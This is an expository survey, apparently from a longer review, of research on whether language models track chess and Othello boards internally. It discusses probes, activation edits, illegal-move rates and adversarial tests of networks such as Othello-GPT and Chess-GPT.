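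The other flawed test compares positions that differ by a single move and counts a small change in the model's evaluation as a success. But Song and colleagues chose pairs whose Stockfish evaluations differed widely, for example by at least 100 centipawns, so a good model should score the two positions differently.

A model can also be consistent without being accurate. If it answered 0 for every position, it would pass all the tests that used valid positions. It would fail another part of the study, which gave models 500 impossible positions, such as ones with a missing king or a pawn on the first row. The models should have refused to evaluate these. Gemini 2.5 Flash rejected 96% of them and DeepSeek Chat 44%.

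### Comparing boards by their legal moves

In *Tracking World States with Language Models*, Harang, Naradowsky and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o the moves of a game and asked for the resulting position in FEN. They scored the answer by comparing the moves available from it with those available from the correct position. Counting correct squares is a poor measure, because a board missing only a king has 63 of 64 squares right, but the game could not continue from it.

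Let $S$ be the true position, $\tilde S$ the position the model wrote, and $A_m(S)$ the set of all legal sequences of $m$ plies from $S$. Then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{|A_m(S)\cap A_m(\tilde S)|}{|A_m(\tilde S)|}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{|A_m(S)\cap A_m(\tilde S)|}{|A_m(S)|}.$$

Precision is the share of sequences from the model's board that are legal on the real board, and recall is the share of sequences from the real board that are legal on the model's board.

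For example, Black has 30 legal moves after 3.Bb5 in the Ruy Lopez. If the model puts the bishop on c4, where it would stand in another common opening, Black has 31, because the pawn on b7 can now advance two squares to b5. Recall for one ply is 30/30 and precision is 30/31, so the misplaced bishop barely affects the measure.

The error has a larger effect on the next move. After 3...a6, White has 32 legal moves on the real board and 33 on the model's. Only 24 have the same start and end squares on both boards, so precision is 24/33 (0.73) and recall is 24/32 (0.75). If the model had placed every piece correctly but written that it was White's turn, a mistake of one character, both measures would be zero from the first ply.

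There are too many move sequences to list, so Harang and colleagues estimate precision by playing random legal moves on the model's board and checking whether they are also legal on the real one. If a constant share $p$ of moves passes this check at each ply, precision after $m$ plies is $p^m$. They used four-ply sequences and 10,000 Lichess games, cut off at lengths from 5 to 50 moves. GPT-4o's average precision was about 0.6 for the shortest games, which corresponds to 88% of moves passing at each ply, and fell to 0.015 as the games got longer. For random boards after five moves, precision was about 0.0008.

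The boards GPT-4o wrote were far better than random, but after long games they were of little use for continuing play. Harang and colleagues treat a correct board as strong evidence that the model has tracked the position, but they don't treat a wrong board as proof that it hasn't, since the model may only have failed to write the position out.

### The sceptics' argument

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus drew a stronger conclusion from such failures. In *Generative AI’s crippling and widespread failure to induce robust models of the world* (June 2025), he argued that language models lack world models, which he defines as persistent, stable and updatable internal representations of some part of the world. Every traditional chess program has one, because it stores the board and updates it after each move. Marcus argues that a language model can get through the Ruy Lopez opening by repeating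 the moves that usually come next, but begins to play illegal moves in the middle of the game, where few positions have occurred before.

In Marcus' best example, ChatGPT correctly explained that a queen cannot jump over a knight, but moved its own queen over one in a game. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 tried to capture a knight with a pawn that was pinned to its king. When GPT-5 was released in August, Marcus reported in *gpt 5 overdue overhyped and underwhelming* that it still had trouble following the rules of chess.

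The same month, *LLMs aren't world models* (yosefk, 2025), a blog post by the programmer Yossi Kreinin, described how he beat a language model by playing weak moves that it was unlikely to have seen. Around move 10, the model tried to move a knight that wasn't there. A more recent model lost track of the board by move 9. Kreinin argues that this is to be expected, because knowing where the pieces are would help only very marginally in predicting the text of chess games and commentary.

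That last step is doubtful, because the location of the pieces in an unfamiliar position determines which moves are possible. A model that tracks the pieces should therefore predict the next move much better than one that doesn't. Whether training produces such tracking has to be tested experimentally.

Some later evidence supports the sceptics. *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (2026) found that GPT-3.5 played illegal moves in 74.7% of positions, GPT-4o in 41.5% and GPT-5 in 33.8%. All three played illegal moves most often in the positions least like those in their training data, as Marcus' account predicts. Leela Chess Zero, a chess program that is also a neural network, played no illegal moves.

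In full games, newer models make far fewer illegal moves. In ChessBenchLLM's *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating*, 83.5% of moves by a November 2024 version of GPT-4o were legal at the first attempt. Among models from autumn 2026, at their best-rated settings, the share was 98.2% for Claude Fable 5.2, 99.5% for GPT-6 Astra and 99.8% for Gemini 4 Carbon, though Claude had played only 11 games and Gemini only 13.

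Even models that rarely make illegal moves can produce anecdotes about them. If errors are independent, a model whose moves are legal 98.2% of the time has a 48% chance of playing 40 moves without an illegal one. At 99.8% the chance is 92%, and at 83.5% it is below one in a thousand. Marcus' pinned-pawn example came from o3, whose moves were legal 99.2% of the time on this leaderboard.

Memorised games cannot explain such results, because most middlegame positions are new. At least some language models have therefore learned that legal moves depend on where the pieces are, and at least one had done so by 2023. GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, a model from that year that does no extended reasoning, played legal moves 99.6% of the time, compared with 47.8% for the related chat model GPT-3.5-turbo.

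But these results don't address yosefk's complaint that models lose track of the board. ChessBenchLLM supplies the FEN, a drawn board and the list of moves every turn, so a model never has to work out the position from the moves alone. Models do have to track the position when they describe a long variation in commentary, and this is where GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 went wrong in ACT-Eval. Marcus also wants a stable model of the board that can be trusted on every move, as in an ordinary chess program, and a 99.8% success rate falls short of that.

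### What the text leaves open

A model can make an illegal move, or write a false sentence like the one about the queen and the bishop, either because its internal board is wrong or because it fails to use a correct one. Hebbar and colleagues attribute the open-weight models' misplaced pieces to weak internal representations of the board, but their data consist only of text and cannot rule out that the models failed to use a correct board.

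In a technical note, Marcus cites research by Jiahai Feng, Stuart Russell and Jacob Steinhardt, who argue that language models can encode simple facts faithfully but decode them unfaithfully. Marcus suspects that encoding also becomes unreliable as the facts become more numerous and complex. If he is right, the model's internal representation of the board should become less accurate as a game goes on. If the problem is decoding instead, that representation could stay accurate even when the model's moves and comments are wrong.

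Correct output also doesn't show whether a model tracks the board in its activations, because a reasoning model can write out the board before it moves and then read the position from its own text. On ChessBenchLLM, GPT-5's moves were legal 91.9% of the time with minimal reasoning and 100% of the time with medium reasoning, although the second figure comes from only 22 games. The extra text may have helped GPT-5 use a board already represented in its activations, or GPT-5 may have kept track of the pieces in the text itself.

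## Do models trained only on move records represent the board?

Small networks trained only on lists of moves are useful for testing whether a model represents the board internally. They are never given a board, a rule or a sentence of English, and they don't write out the position before moving, so if they track the board, they must do so in their activations. Toshniwal et al. had already trained such networks on chess, but tested them through prompts and did not examine their activations.

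### Reading a square from the activations

Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained a network called Chess-GPT on chess games and then trained a separate probe for each of the 64 squares. A square has 13 possible contents, because it is either empty or holds one of six kinds of piece in one of two colours. The probe for square $i$ takes the activations after layer $l$, a list $A_l$ of 512 numbers, and computes

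$$P_{i,l} = \mathrm{softmax}(A_l W_{i,l}).$$

Here $W_{i,l}$ is a table of weights with 512 rows and 13 columns, one column for each possible content. Multiplying the activations by the weights in column $k$ and adding up the results gives a score $z_k$. The softmax turns the 13 scores into probabilities:

$$P(k) = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{13} e^{z_j}}.$$

After 1.e4 e5 2.Nf3, for example, the probe for f3 should give most of the probability to a white knight, and the probe for g1 should give most to "empty". The square g1 never appears in the record, so a reader has to work out that the knight came from there.

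Training adjusts the probe's weights so that its predictions match the real board as often as possible, and leaves the network unchanged. Karvonen trained the probes on 10,000 games and tested them on another 10,000, and kept all 20,000 out of the network's training data.

A probe might score highly on the test games even if the network does not represent the board, because the probe is itself trained and could compute the answer from cruder information in the activations. Karvonen's probes are linear, so they can only add up weighted activations, which limits what they can compute. The board is not a weighted sum of the moves, because whether White still has a bishop on b5, for example, depends on whether a later move captured it or moved it away.

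The most important control is to train the same kind of probe on an untrained network, whose weights are still random. Such a network's activations carry some information about the moves but reflect no learning about chess, so the probe's score shows how well it can do without anything the network has learned. *Linear Pin Representations and the Limits of Patching Evidence*, a study of another chess network, adds further controls. One trains the probe on random labels to see how much it can memorise, and another changes the activations along a "placebo" direction that represents a different concept.

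Tests on chess also need to leave out pieces on their starting squares. Most pieces are still there early in a game, and a character's place in the text shows how early it is, so that place alone is enough to guess much of an early board. Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, read the board from a chess network's first layer, which contains very little information about it. Their F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed pieces and false alarms, was 0.01 without the pieces on their starting squares and 0.52 with them.

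### Othello-GPT

The first results of this kind came from Othello. Players take turns placing discs on an 8×8 board. Each new disc must enclose a line of the opponent's discs between itself and another of the player's discs, and the enclosed discs change colour. A single move can therefore change the discs on several squares, but the record lists only the square where the player placed the new disc.

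Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, to continue move records of Othello games. They trained one version on 20 million games of random legal moves and another on about 112,000 championship games. In new games, the first version's preferred move was illegal 0.01% of the time and the second version's 5.17%, compared with 93.29% for an untrained network. To test for memorisation, they trained a further version without games that begin with C5, one of the four possible first moves. Its preferred move was illegal only 0.02% of the time.

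Li and colleagues trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty from Othello-GPT's activations. Linear probes were wrong on at least 20.4% of squares, not much better than the 26.7% for an untrained network. Nonlinear probes, which are small two-layer networks, did far better. Their error was 11.3% after the first layer and stayed between 1.7% and 4.6% from the fourth layer on, with the lowest error after the seventh. On an untrained network, the error of nonlinear probes was never below 25.4%.

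However, a nonlinear probe can do more of the computation itself. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a recent overview, raises the concern that the probe, rather than the network, may have computed the board. The result for the untrained network partly addresses this concern, because the probe could not compute the board from a random mixture of the same moves. But the trained network might have done most of the computation and the probe the rest.

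### Why "mine" and "yours" worked

In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) trained linear probes on the same network. They labelled each square "mine" if its disc belonged to the player about to move, "yours" if it belonged to the opponent, or "empty". These probes were wrong on 0.4% of squares at the best layer, compared with 25% for linear probes trained to distinguish black from white.

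Some arithmetic explains the difference. For an occupied square, let $m$ be $+1$ if the disc is "mine" and $-1$ if it is "yours", and let $s$ be $+1$ if Black is to move and $-1$ if White is. The colour of the disc is then

$$c = m \cdot s,$$

with $+1$ for black and $-1$ for white. A linear probe can only compute a weighted sum, $am + bs + d$, and it would have to be positive for black discs and negative for white ones. The two cases with a black disc require $a+b+d>0$ and $-a-b+d>0$, which together imply that $d$ is positive. The two cases with a white disc imply in the same way that $d$ is negative. So if the network stores whose disc it is and whose turn it is, no linear probe can combine them into a colour.

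Empty squares are the same in both codings. A linear probe for black and white should therefore still recognise the empty squares, which make up about 47% of the board over a whole game, but have to guess the colours of the rest. It would be right on about $47 + 53/2 = 73.5\%$ of squares, close to the 75% that Nanda and colleagues measured. A nonlinear probe can compute the product, so the probes in the original study probably contributed only this one step.

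The coding also suits the game, because labelling discs "mine" and "yours" makes the rule for a legal move the same for both players. Nanda and colleagues found matching structure in the network's attention heads, which bring in information from earlier moves. Some heads attend only to the moves of the player whose turn it is, and others only to the opponent's.

A failed probe may therefore mean only that the researchers chose the wrong labels. This can affect chess results too. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) applies linear probes for absolute colours to the final layer only, so a low score would not rule out a board representation in the network.

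According to *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), the directions in a model's internal state that encode neighbouring squares lie next to each other and together reproduce the grid of the board. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because Li and colleagues found a jumbled version of the same grid in probes fitted to an untrained network.

Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, tested for structure shared across squares. Their probe learns one code for each square and one for each possible content, and combines the two, instead of learning a separate direction for every pair. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, compared such a probe with an ordinary linear one. The tensor product probe had 58% as many weights but was right on 99.2% of squares,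 compared with 99.4% for the linear probe. Othello-GPT therefore seems to represent "mine" in a similar way on different squares.

### Changing the internal board

A probe can read a fact that the network never uses. To find out whether Othello-GPT uses its internal board, Li and colleagues changed one disc on it and checked whether the network's moves changed accordingly. They adjusted the activations $x$ in small steps until the probe reported the new board $B'$:

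$$x' = x - \alpha\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(p(x), B')}{\partial x},$$

where $p(x)$ is the probe's output, $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far it is from $B'$, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the step. A change in one layer was not enough, since the next layer could restore the original disc. They therefore repeated the change in every layer from the fourth on.

If the new board has $N$ legal moves, the test takes the network's $N$ most probable moves and counts the illegal moves among them plus the legal moves missing from them, so each wrong move counts as two errors. With its activations unchanged, the network averaged 2.68 errors per position, or 1.34 wrong moves. After the change, it averaged 0.12 errors, or about one wrong move every 17 positions.

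Li and colleagues repeated the test on 1,000 boards that no legal game can produce. The average number of errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06. Memorised games can't explain this, because none of the training games contained these boards.

Nanda and colleagues did the same with a single addition per layer, $x' = x + \alpha p_d$, where $p_d$ is the probe's direction for "mine", "yours" or "empty". Changing the owner of a disc this way reduced the errors from 2.72 to 0.10, and erasing a disc reduced them from 2.73 to 0.02. An arbitrary disturbance would be unlikely to produce the legal moves of one particular board, so the later layers must use these directions. However, late in the game the network often gets the legal moves right in an earlier layer than the full board.

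In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) studied how the network gets from the board to the moves. For 913 of the 2,048 neurons (single units) in one later layer, a short decision tree could predict the neuron's activity from the contents of squares. Some of these neurons respond when a particular diagonal makes a particular move legal. When Singh and colleagues switched off the neurons for one such pattern, the move lost more of its probability in positions where that pattern made it legal than in positions where another pattern did.

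### Chess-GPT

All these edits used the version of Othello-GPT trained on random games. The version trained on championship games had a less accurate internal board, with a nonlinear probe error of 9.4% at best, and edits to it worked poorly. This left open whether networks learn a usable board from games played by people. Karvonen suspected that there were too few championship games, and turned to chess, for which far more games are available.

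Chess-GPT comes in two sizes, one with 8 layers and 25 million parameters and the other with 16 layers and 50 million. Karvonen trained both on 16 million games from Lichess, about 120 times as many human games as had been available for Othello. The models process text one character at a time, using only the 32 characters needed to write chess games, and were trained only to predict the next character.

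The smaller network's moves were legal 99.6% of the time and the larger one's 99.8%. Against Stockfish at its lowest level, which Karvonen puts at about 1300 Elo, they scored 46% and 64% respectively. In a sample of 100 of the network's games, none still matched a game in the training data by the tenth turn.

Following Nanda and colleagues, Karvonen trained one set of probes for White's moves and another for Black's. Within each set, "mine" always means the same colour, so the problem with the product does not arise. The table gives the share of squares that each game's probes got wrong at their best layer.

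| Network | Probe | Study | Trained (% wrong) | Untrained (% wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Othello-GPT | Linear, black/white/empty | Li and colleagues | 20.4 | 26.7 |
| Othello-GPT | Nonlinear, black/white/empty | Li and colleagues | 1.7 | 25.4 |
| Othello-GPT | Linear, mine/yours/empty | Nanda and colleagues | 0.4 | 63.0 |
| Chess-GPT, 8 layers | Linear, 13 contents | Karvonen | 0.9 | 25.0 |
| Chess-GPT, 16 layers | Linear, 13 contents | Karvonen | 0.4 | 25.3 |

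The 63% error rate is a poor baseline, because a probe that always answered "empty" would be wrong on only about 53% of squares. The chess baselines are more useful. An untrained network gets 75% of squares right because many squares are empty and many pieces haven't moved. Training removes nearly all the remaining errors. For example, F1 for the player's own knights rises from about 0.5 to 0.99 or more.

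An error rate of 0.4% per square is about one wrong square for every four 64-square boards. If no two errors fell on the same board, about a quarter of the boards would contain one. For the smaller network, that share could be more than half. A score of over 99% per square therefore does not mean that the whole board is right 99% of the time. Some of these errors may come from the probe rather than the network.

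The board also appears later in the larger network. The probes are most accurate at layer 6 of the smaller network, but don't reach comparable accuracy in the larger one until layer 12. The larger network represents the board slightly more accurately, although working it out earlier could have left more layers for choosing a move. It also estimates the players' skill, most accurately in its last layer.

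To edit the board, Karvonen first found the piece that the network was about to move, for example a white pawn on c2. The probe for c2 has a column of weights for "my pawn", with one weight for each activation. Karvonen subtracted a multiple of this column from the activations and left the text of the game unchanged. Karvonen explains in a blog post, *Manipulating Chess-GPT’s World Model*, that this should erase the pawn, because the probe can only give a high score to a pawn on c2 if its weights point in roughly the same direction as the network's representation of that pawn.

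Karvonen did this in 5,000 positions and sampled five moves in each. The table gives the percentage of moves that were legal on the real board and on the board without the piece.

| Network | Legal on the real board | Legal without the piece |
|---|---|---|
| 16 layers, unedited | 99.9 | 40.5 |
| 16 layers, edited | 85.4 | 92.0 |
| 8 layers, unedited | 99.8 | 41.0 |
| 8 layers, edited | 81.8 | 90.4 |

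The rise from about 41% to over 90% is not conclusive evidence that the edit made the network treat c2 as empty. Nearly all the illegal moves before the edit were moves by the deleted piece, so an edit that only stopped the network from moving that piece would produce a similar rise.

The fall in the other column is better evidence. After the edit, 14.6% of the larger network's moves were illegal on the real board, but only 8.0% were illegal on the board without the piece. At least 6.6% of its moves were therefore legal only if the piece was gone. Karvonen gives the example of a queen that moves from d3 to c2 as if the square were empty, although the pawn still stands there on the real board.

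The edits are crude. Erasing the pawn on c2 also made the other white pawns less distinct to the probes. If the edit is too weak, the network keeps moving the erased piece, and if it is too strong, the network produces random characters. Karvonen could get about 98% legal moves by trying many strengths for each position, but this is an upper limit because it depends on choosing the strength after seeing the result. It is unclear whether the failures at a fixed strength come from the method or from flaws in the network's representation of the board.

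### Other networks and other rules

All the probes described so far learned from boards that researchers had labelled. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) looked for a test that didn't need such labels. They trained seven types of language model on Othello moves and aligned the features of one with those of another, without specifying in advance which features corresponded. They found that the aligned features were highly similar.

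If separately trained networks arrive at the same arrangement, it must come from the games rather than from a probe. But the arrangement need not be a board, because the networks would also resemble each other if they had all learned which squares tend to follow one another in the records.

A move record alone does not determine the board, which also depends on the rules. In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained networks simultaneously on two games whose move records look alike. In one variant, NoMidFlip, a move flips only the two discs at the ends of an enclosed line, so in a line of three the middle disc keeps its colour. The same list of moves can then be legal in both games but lead to different boards.

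Chawla and colleagues found that a network trained on both ordinary Othello and a variant called NoMidFlip used largely the same board representation for both games. A probe trained on ordinary Othello could be used to edit the network's representation of the board in NoMidFlip games almost as well as a probe trained on NoMidFlip. The representations differed mainly on squares whose contents are likely to differ under the two sets of rules. A component in layer 4 marks these squares, and one attention head in layer 5 passes on information about which game's rules apply.

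To test this, Chawla and colleagues took lists of moves that fit both games and looked at the next moves that only one of the games allows. The network gave 48% of its probability for these moves to those allowed only in ordinary Othello. Pushing the components in layers 4 and 5 towards ordinary Othello raised this share to 68%, and pushing them towards NoMidFlip lowered it to 1%. Pushing the next most influential head in layer 5 made no difference.

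In another experiment, the second game was ordinary Othello with the names of the squares shuffled. The probe directions for the two games looked unrelated, with a similarity of 0.03, but one rotation per layer raised this to 0.98. The network had evidently learned the same board under two sets of names. Randomised directions reached 0.68 when aligned the same way, so alignment alone can produce a fairly high similarity. A high similarity between aligned features, as in Yuan and Søgaard's comparison, therefore means little without a baseline from the same set-up.

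The network did not always represent both boards accurately. In a third variant, DelFlank, enclosed discs disappear, and a new disc only has to touch one of the player's own. Almost no random DelFlank games are still legal in ordinary Othello after the first dozen moves, so Chawla and colleagues constructed longer move sequences that fit both games and probed layer 5. The probe recovered the ordinary board correctly on about 99% of squares, but the DelFlank board on only 67%. Pushing the activations in layer 2 towards DelFlank raised the DelFlank figure to 77%. The network's activations had come to favour the far more likely game early on, and its representation of the other board had deteriorated. An internal board can therefore be accurate under one set of rules but wrong under the rules that actually apply.

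### Does the network register illegal moves?

Cao and colleagues asked whether Othello-GPT also represents the rules. They took games of random legal moves, replaced one move with an illegal one, and probed the activations at that point. Each illegal move either put a disc on an occupied square, enclosed no discs, or would have been legal only for the opponent.

A linear probe separated legal from illegal moves with an AUC of 0.94 in games it was not trained on. (The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen illegal move scores higher than a randomly chosen legal one, so guessing would give 0.5.) A second probe, which also classified the kind of violation, was right 78% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. It was least accurate on discs placed on occupied squares, although the rule against this is the simplest of the three.

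Cao and colleagues also built a detector that needs no examples of illegal moves. It measures how far the activations shift from one move to the next, and treats unusually small shifts as a sign of a violation. Its AUC was 0.68, or 0.75 when they first applied a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the activations as a combination of a few components from a large set. At the threshold they chose, the version without the autoencoder also flagged 37% of legal moves.

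The researchers inserted these illegal moves, so the results may not apply to the network's own mistakes. If the network plays an illegal move because its internal board is wrong, it will presumably represent that move as legal. A detector of this kind would then miss the move, because it can only catch moves that contradict the internal board.

### General-purpose language models

Othello-GPT can only name squares, and Chess-GPT can only write down games. Their moves are their only statements, so they cannot answer questions such as whether the queen attacks the bishop. General-purpose language models can, but no published study appears to probe their activations for the pieces on a chessboard. Harang and colleagues tested such models through their output because probes depend on the activations of one particular model. Companies also do not release the activations of their strongest models.

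Researchers could run the experiment on an open-weight model such as Qwen3-8B. They could give it the moves of a game, try to read the board from its activations before it writes about the position, and compare the result with its commentary. Until someone does this, it remains unknown whether the pieces that such models misplace in their commentary are also misplaced on an internal board, or whether the models have such a board at all.

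## Does the model rely on the board it represents?

Reading a fact from a network's activations does not show that the network uses it. The edits to Othello-GPT and Chess-GPT showed that the internal board can influence the moves, but not that it determines them in every position. Both networks still play a few illegal moves, and the edits do not show whether the internal board was wrong in those positions or the network did not use it.

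### Where in the network an edit works

Davis, Vasquez Ferrer and Sukthankar (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of Probes for Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models*, trained a 12-layer network on the records of 94 million Lichess games. Like Karvonen, they took the piece the network was about to move and erased it by subtracting the probe's direction for that piece. The edit raised the total probability the network gave to moves that were legal without the piece from 41% to 89%. A random change of the same size left the network's first choice unchanged in almost 99% of cases, so the direction of the edit matters as well as its size.

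As with Karvonen's edits, much of this rise could come from the network no longer moving one piece. One example in the same study is harder to explain that way. After 1.e4 d5, the network gave 76% of its probability to White's e4 pawn capturing the pawn on d5. Davis and colleagues then edited the internal board so that Black's pawns stood on d7 and e5 instead of d5 and e7. White's e4 pawn now had nothing to capture and could not advance. The network almost stopped moving that pawn and gave 76% to moving the pawn on d2. Since the edit did not change e4 itself, the network must have taken the neighbouring squares into account.

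The edits had almost no effect in the first layer, began to work well in layer 3 and became less effective after layer 7, although the probes could still read 94% of squares correctly from the last layer. Davis and colleagues explain that early edits come before the network has worked out the board, and late edits come after it has used the board. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, also found that the effect of Othello-GPT's internal board on its moves depends on the layer and the size of the network.

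An edit can also fail because it changes the activations along the wrong direction. When Davis and colleagues used directions from sparse autoencoders, only about 41% of the probability went to moves that were legal with the piece removed, barely more than with no edit. Edits along the probe's directions had already worked in the same network, so this failure can't mean that the network doesn't use its board representation.

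### Many local rules

Othello-GPT seems to have learned many separate rules for turning over discs, each for a few particular squares, whereas an ordinary Othello program applies one rule everywhere on the board. In 2024, researchers found a neuron in an early layer that follows one of these separate rules: if the opponent has just played on A4, and there are discs on B4 and C4, mark B4, C4 and D4 as "yours", meaning the opponent's. The rule does not depend on whose discs were on B4 and C4, so it sometimes marks discs that the move did not turn over, and later layers then correct the board. The neuron does nothing for the equivalent squares in another row.

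The architecture may encourage such shortcuts. When a transformer processes a move, each layer can use information from earlier moves only if lower layers computed it. If the network finishes computing the board in layer 5, layer 1 can't use that result for the next move. The network has to reconstruct much of the board within a few layers, and many rough rules applied in parallel can do that quickly.

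The decision trees that Singh and colleagues fitted to Othello-GPT's neurons support this account for the step from the board to the moves. The network still predicted legal moves accurately when they replaced the neurons that the trees described well with the trees' output, but its performance dropped sharply when they removed those neurons.

Switching off only the neurons for a single pattern of discs had less effect. For moves outside the central 16 squares, the move's probability fell below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of the positions where that pattern made it legal, compared with 0.8% where a different pattern did. Other parts of the network must therefore also support the move. Singh and colleagues point to circuits that carry changes of ownership from one move to the next and don't follow local rules of this kind, so the network is only partly a collection of such rules.

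All of this is consistent with an internal board, because the rules for legal moves take the contents of squares as their input. But a network with hundreds of local rules can be right in nearly every test position and still lack a rule for one pattern near one edge, whereas a mistake in a single rule that a program applies everywhere would soon show up.

### Looking for illegal moves

Such gaps are easier to find by searching for them than by playing ordinary test games. In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, published in February 2026, András Balogh and Márk Jelasity did this for chess. They call a model sound if it never produces an illegal move after any legal sequence of moves. Let $W(s)$ be the set of legal moves after the sequence $s$, and let $m(s)$ be the model's move. The model is sound if

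$$m(s) \in W(s) \quad \text{for every legal } s \text{ with } W(s) \neq \emptyset.$$

A single illegal move shows that a model is not sound, but a model may still be unsound after any number of legal moves. Soundness doesn't depend on playing well, so a model that always chose the worst legal move would be sound.

Balogh and Jelasity had a program play White against each network. In their strongest attack, the program considers every legal move $a$ and looks at the probabilities $M$ that the network would then give to illegal replies $b$. It plays the move after which the most probable illegal reply is as probable as possible:

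$$a^* = \arg\max_{a \in W(s)} \; \max_{b \notin W(sa)} M(b \mid sa).$$

The attacker's own moves are always legal. It wins if the network replies with an illegal move or wrongly treats the game as over.

Balogh and Jelasity trained 24 networks, using six collections of games and four training methods. In ordinary test games, 99.75% to 99.98% of the moves made by the 12 networks trained on the largest collections were legal. None of the 24 was sound, and against most of them at least one attack succeeded almost every time.

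The networks most resistant to attack were trained by ordinary next-token prediction on 16 million human games from Lichess. Against the plain version, the strongest attack succeeded in just under 40% of games that began with openings from the training data. Balogh and Jelasity then began the games with random legal moves by both sides. The table shows the percentage of games in which each opponent succeeded, by the number of random opening plies.

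| How the opponent chooses its moves | 20 plies | 40 plies | 60 plies |
|---|---|---|---|
| To provoke an illegal reply | 66.7 | 78.5 | 86.4 |
| At random | 24.4 | 36.0 | 49.5 |
| The legal move the network expects least | 16.5 | 27.0 | 37.4 |
| The legal move the network expects most | 20.3 | 24.4 | 35.1 |
| To make the board probe as wrong as possible | 8.0 | 14.8 | 24.5 |

In ordinary test games, 99.85% of this network's moves were legal. At that error rate, it would make an illegal move in about 10% of games in which it played 70 moves, whoever its opponent was. Its errors must therefore be concentrated in unfamiliar positions, which an opponent can steer it into. Balogh and Jelasity suggest that the network looks sound in ordinary games because it keeps choosing good, familiar moves, which lead to positions like those in its training data.

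Some of the other failures reveal less about how the network represents the board. The training games were at most 150 plies long, and many networks trained to predict all legal moves, rather than the move played, became unreliable as soon as a game went beyond that length. Under the strongest attack, a network trained on 10 million random games wrongly predicted the end of the game slightly more often than it produced an illegal move. Both errors break the rules, but a network can be wrong about whether the game is over and still have every piece in the right place.

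The kind of illegal move a network makes hints at the cause. If a network tries to move a piece from an empty square, or to move one of its opponent's pieces, its internal board is probably wrong. More often, the networks tried to move a piece that was blocked or could not answer a check, or broke a more specific rule, for example by jumping over a piece. Balogh and Jelasity point out that these more common errors can come either from a wrong board or from a failure to apply the rules to a correct one.

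### What can a probe of the last layer settle?

Balogh and Jelasity conclude that the board they could read with a probe had little or no effect on the moves of most of their networks. Part of their evidence is that the opponent in the last row of the table made the probe less accurate but provoked fewer rule violations than an opponent that moved at random. If the network used the board that the probe reads to choose its moves, making the probe less accurate should have been a much better way to provoke violations.

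Balogh and Jelasity also trained some networks both to predict moves and to make the board readable to the probe. For the Lichess network, this raised the probe's accuracy from 97% of squares to almost 100%. After 60 random plies, the strongest attack still succeeded in 80% of games, compared with 86% without the extra training. They consider the benefit negligible, but this may be too strict, because the random opponent's success rate fell from 50% to 34%. The extra training may therefore have helped in unfamiliar positions, though with only one network per training method, chance differences between training runs could also explain the gap.

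They then checked whether the illegal moves provoked by the probe-confusing opponent were legal on the board that the probe read from the network. For the Lichess network, they report a share of 0.19, or 0.02 with the extra training. In the caption, this is the share of illegal moves that were legal on the probe's board, but in the text it is the share that were illegal there too.

Only the caption can be right, because a move that is illegal on the real board will almost always be illegal on the board of a probe that reads nearly every square correctly. The share of these illegal moves that are legal on the probe's board should therefore be close to zero, as it is for the most accurate probes. The reported share also falls as the probes become more accurate. This means that about 81% of the Lichess network's illegal moves were also illegal on the board that a probe read from its last layer.

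The remaining evidence comes from gradients. For any position, one can calculate the small change to the activations that would reduce the probe's error fastest. One can do the same for the error in predicting the next move. If $g_B$ and $g_M$ are the directions of these two changes, the cosine distance between them is

$$1 - \cos\theta = 1 - \frac{g_B \cdot g_M}{\lVert g_B \rVert \, \lVert g_M \rVert}.$$

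The distance is 0 if the directions are the same and 1 if they are at right angles. The averages for the 24 networks ranged from 0.966 to 1.000, which corresponds to angles of 88 to 90 degrees. A small change that improves the probe's board therefore has almost no effect on the predicted move. Balogh and Jelasity conclude that the two tasks use independent parts of the activations.

This is weaker evidence than it seems. Each layer of these networks has 768 numbers per token, and in that many dimensions almost any two directions are nearly at right angles. The study has no comparison with two tasks known to share information. An almost perfect probe also has hardly any error left to reduce, so the direction of its gradient means little. The distance was 1.000 for three networks with such probes.

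The choice of layer is a bigger problem. The last layer's activations go straight into the calculation of the next token's probabilities, so no later layer can use the board to compute a move. A network that derived all its moves from its board would have done so in earlier layers, and the board in the last layer could be left over from that computation. Davis and colleagues' network has the same number of layers, and edits to its board worked best in layers 3 to 7. A probe of the last layer can show that the board stored there does not directly set the move, but not that earlier layers made no use of the board.

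This could also explain why a network plays moves that are illegal on the board represented in its last layer. It may have chosen the move in a middle layer, when the internal board still contained an error, and corrected the board afterwards. In Davis and colleagues' network, the probes were right on 90% of squares in layer 3 and 95% in layer 7. Probing the middle layers at each illegal move could test this explanation, but Balogh and Jelasity probed only the last layer.

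### A map of Manhattan

A similar dispute concerns networks that give directions in Manhattan. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on routes between the pickup and drop-off points of taxi rides. Each route consists of an origin, a destination and a list of turns. The training data included no map, but nearly 100% of the turns the networks predicted were possible, and they usually found the shortest path.

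Vafa and colleagues argue that such a score can be misleading, and illustrate this with a variant of Connect Four. Players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full, and any column with room is a legal move. If the board has 1,000 rows, a program that ignores the board and picks a column at random will choose a legal move in more than 99% of positions. A test of single moves would hardly distinguish this program from one that tracks the discs.

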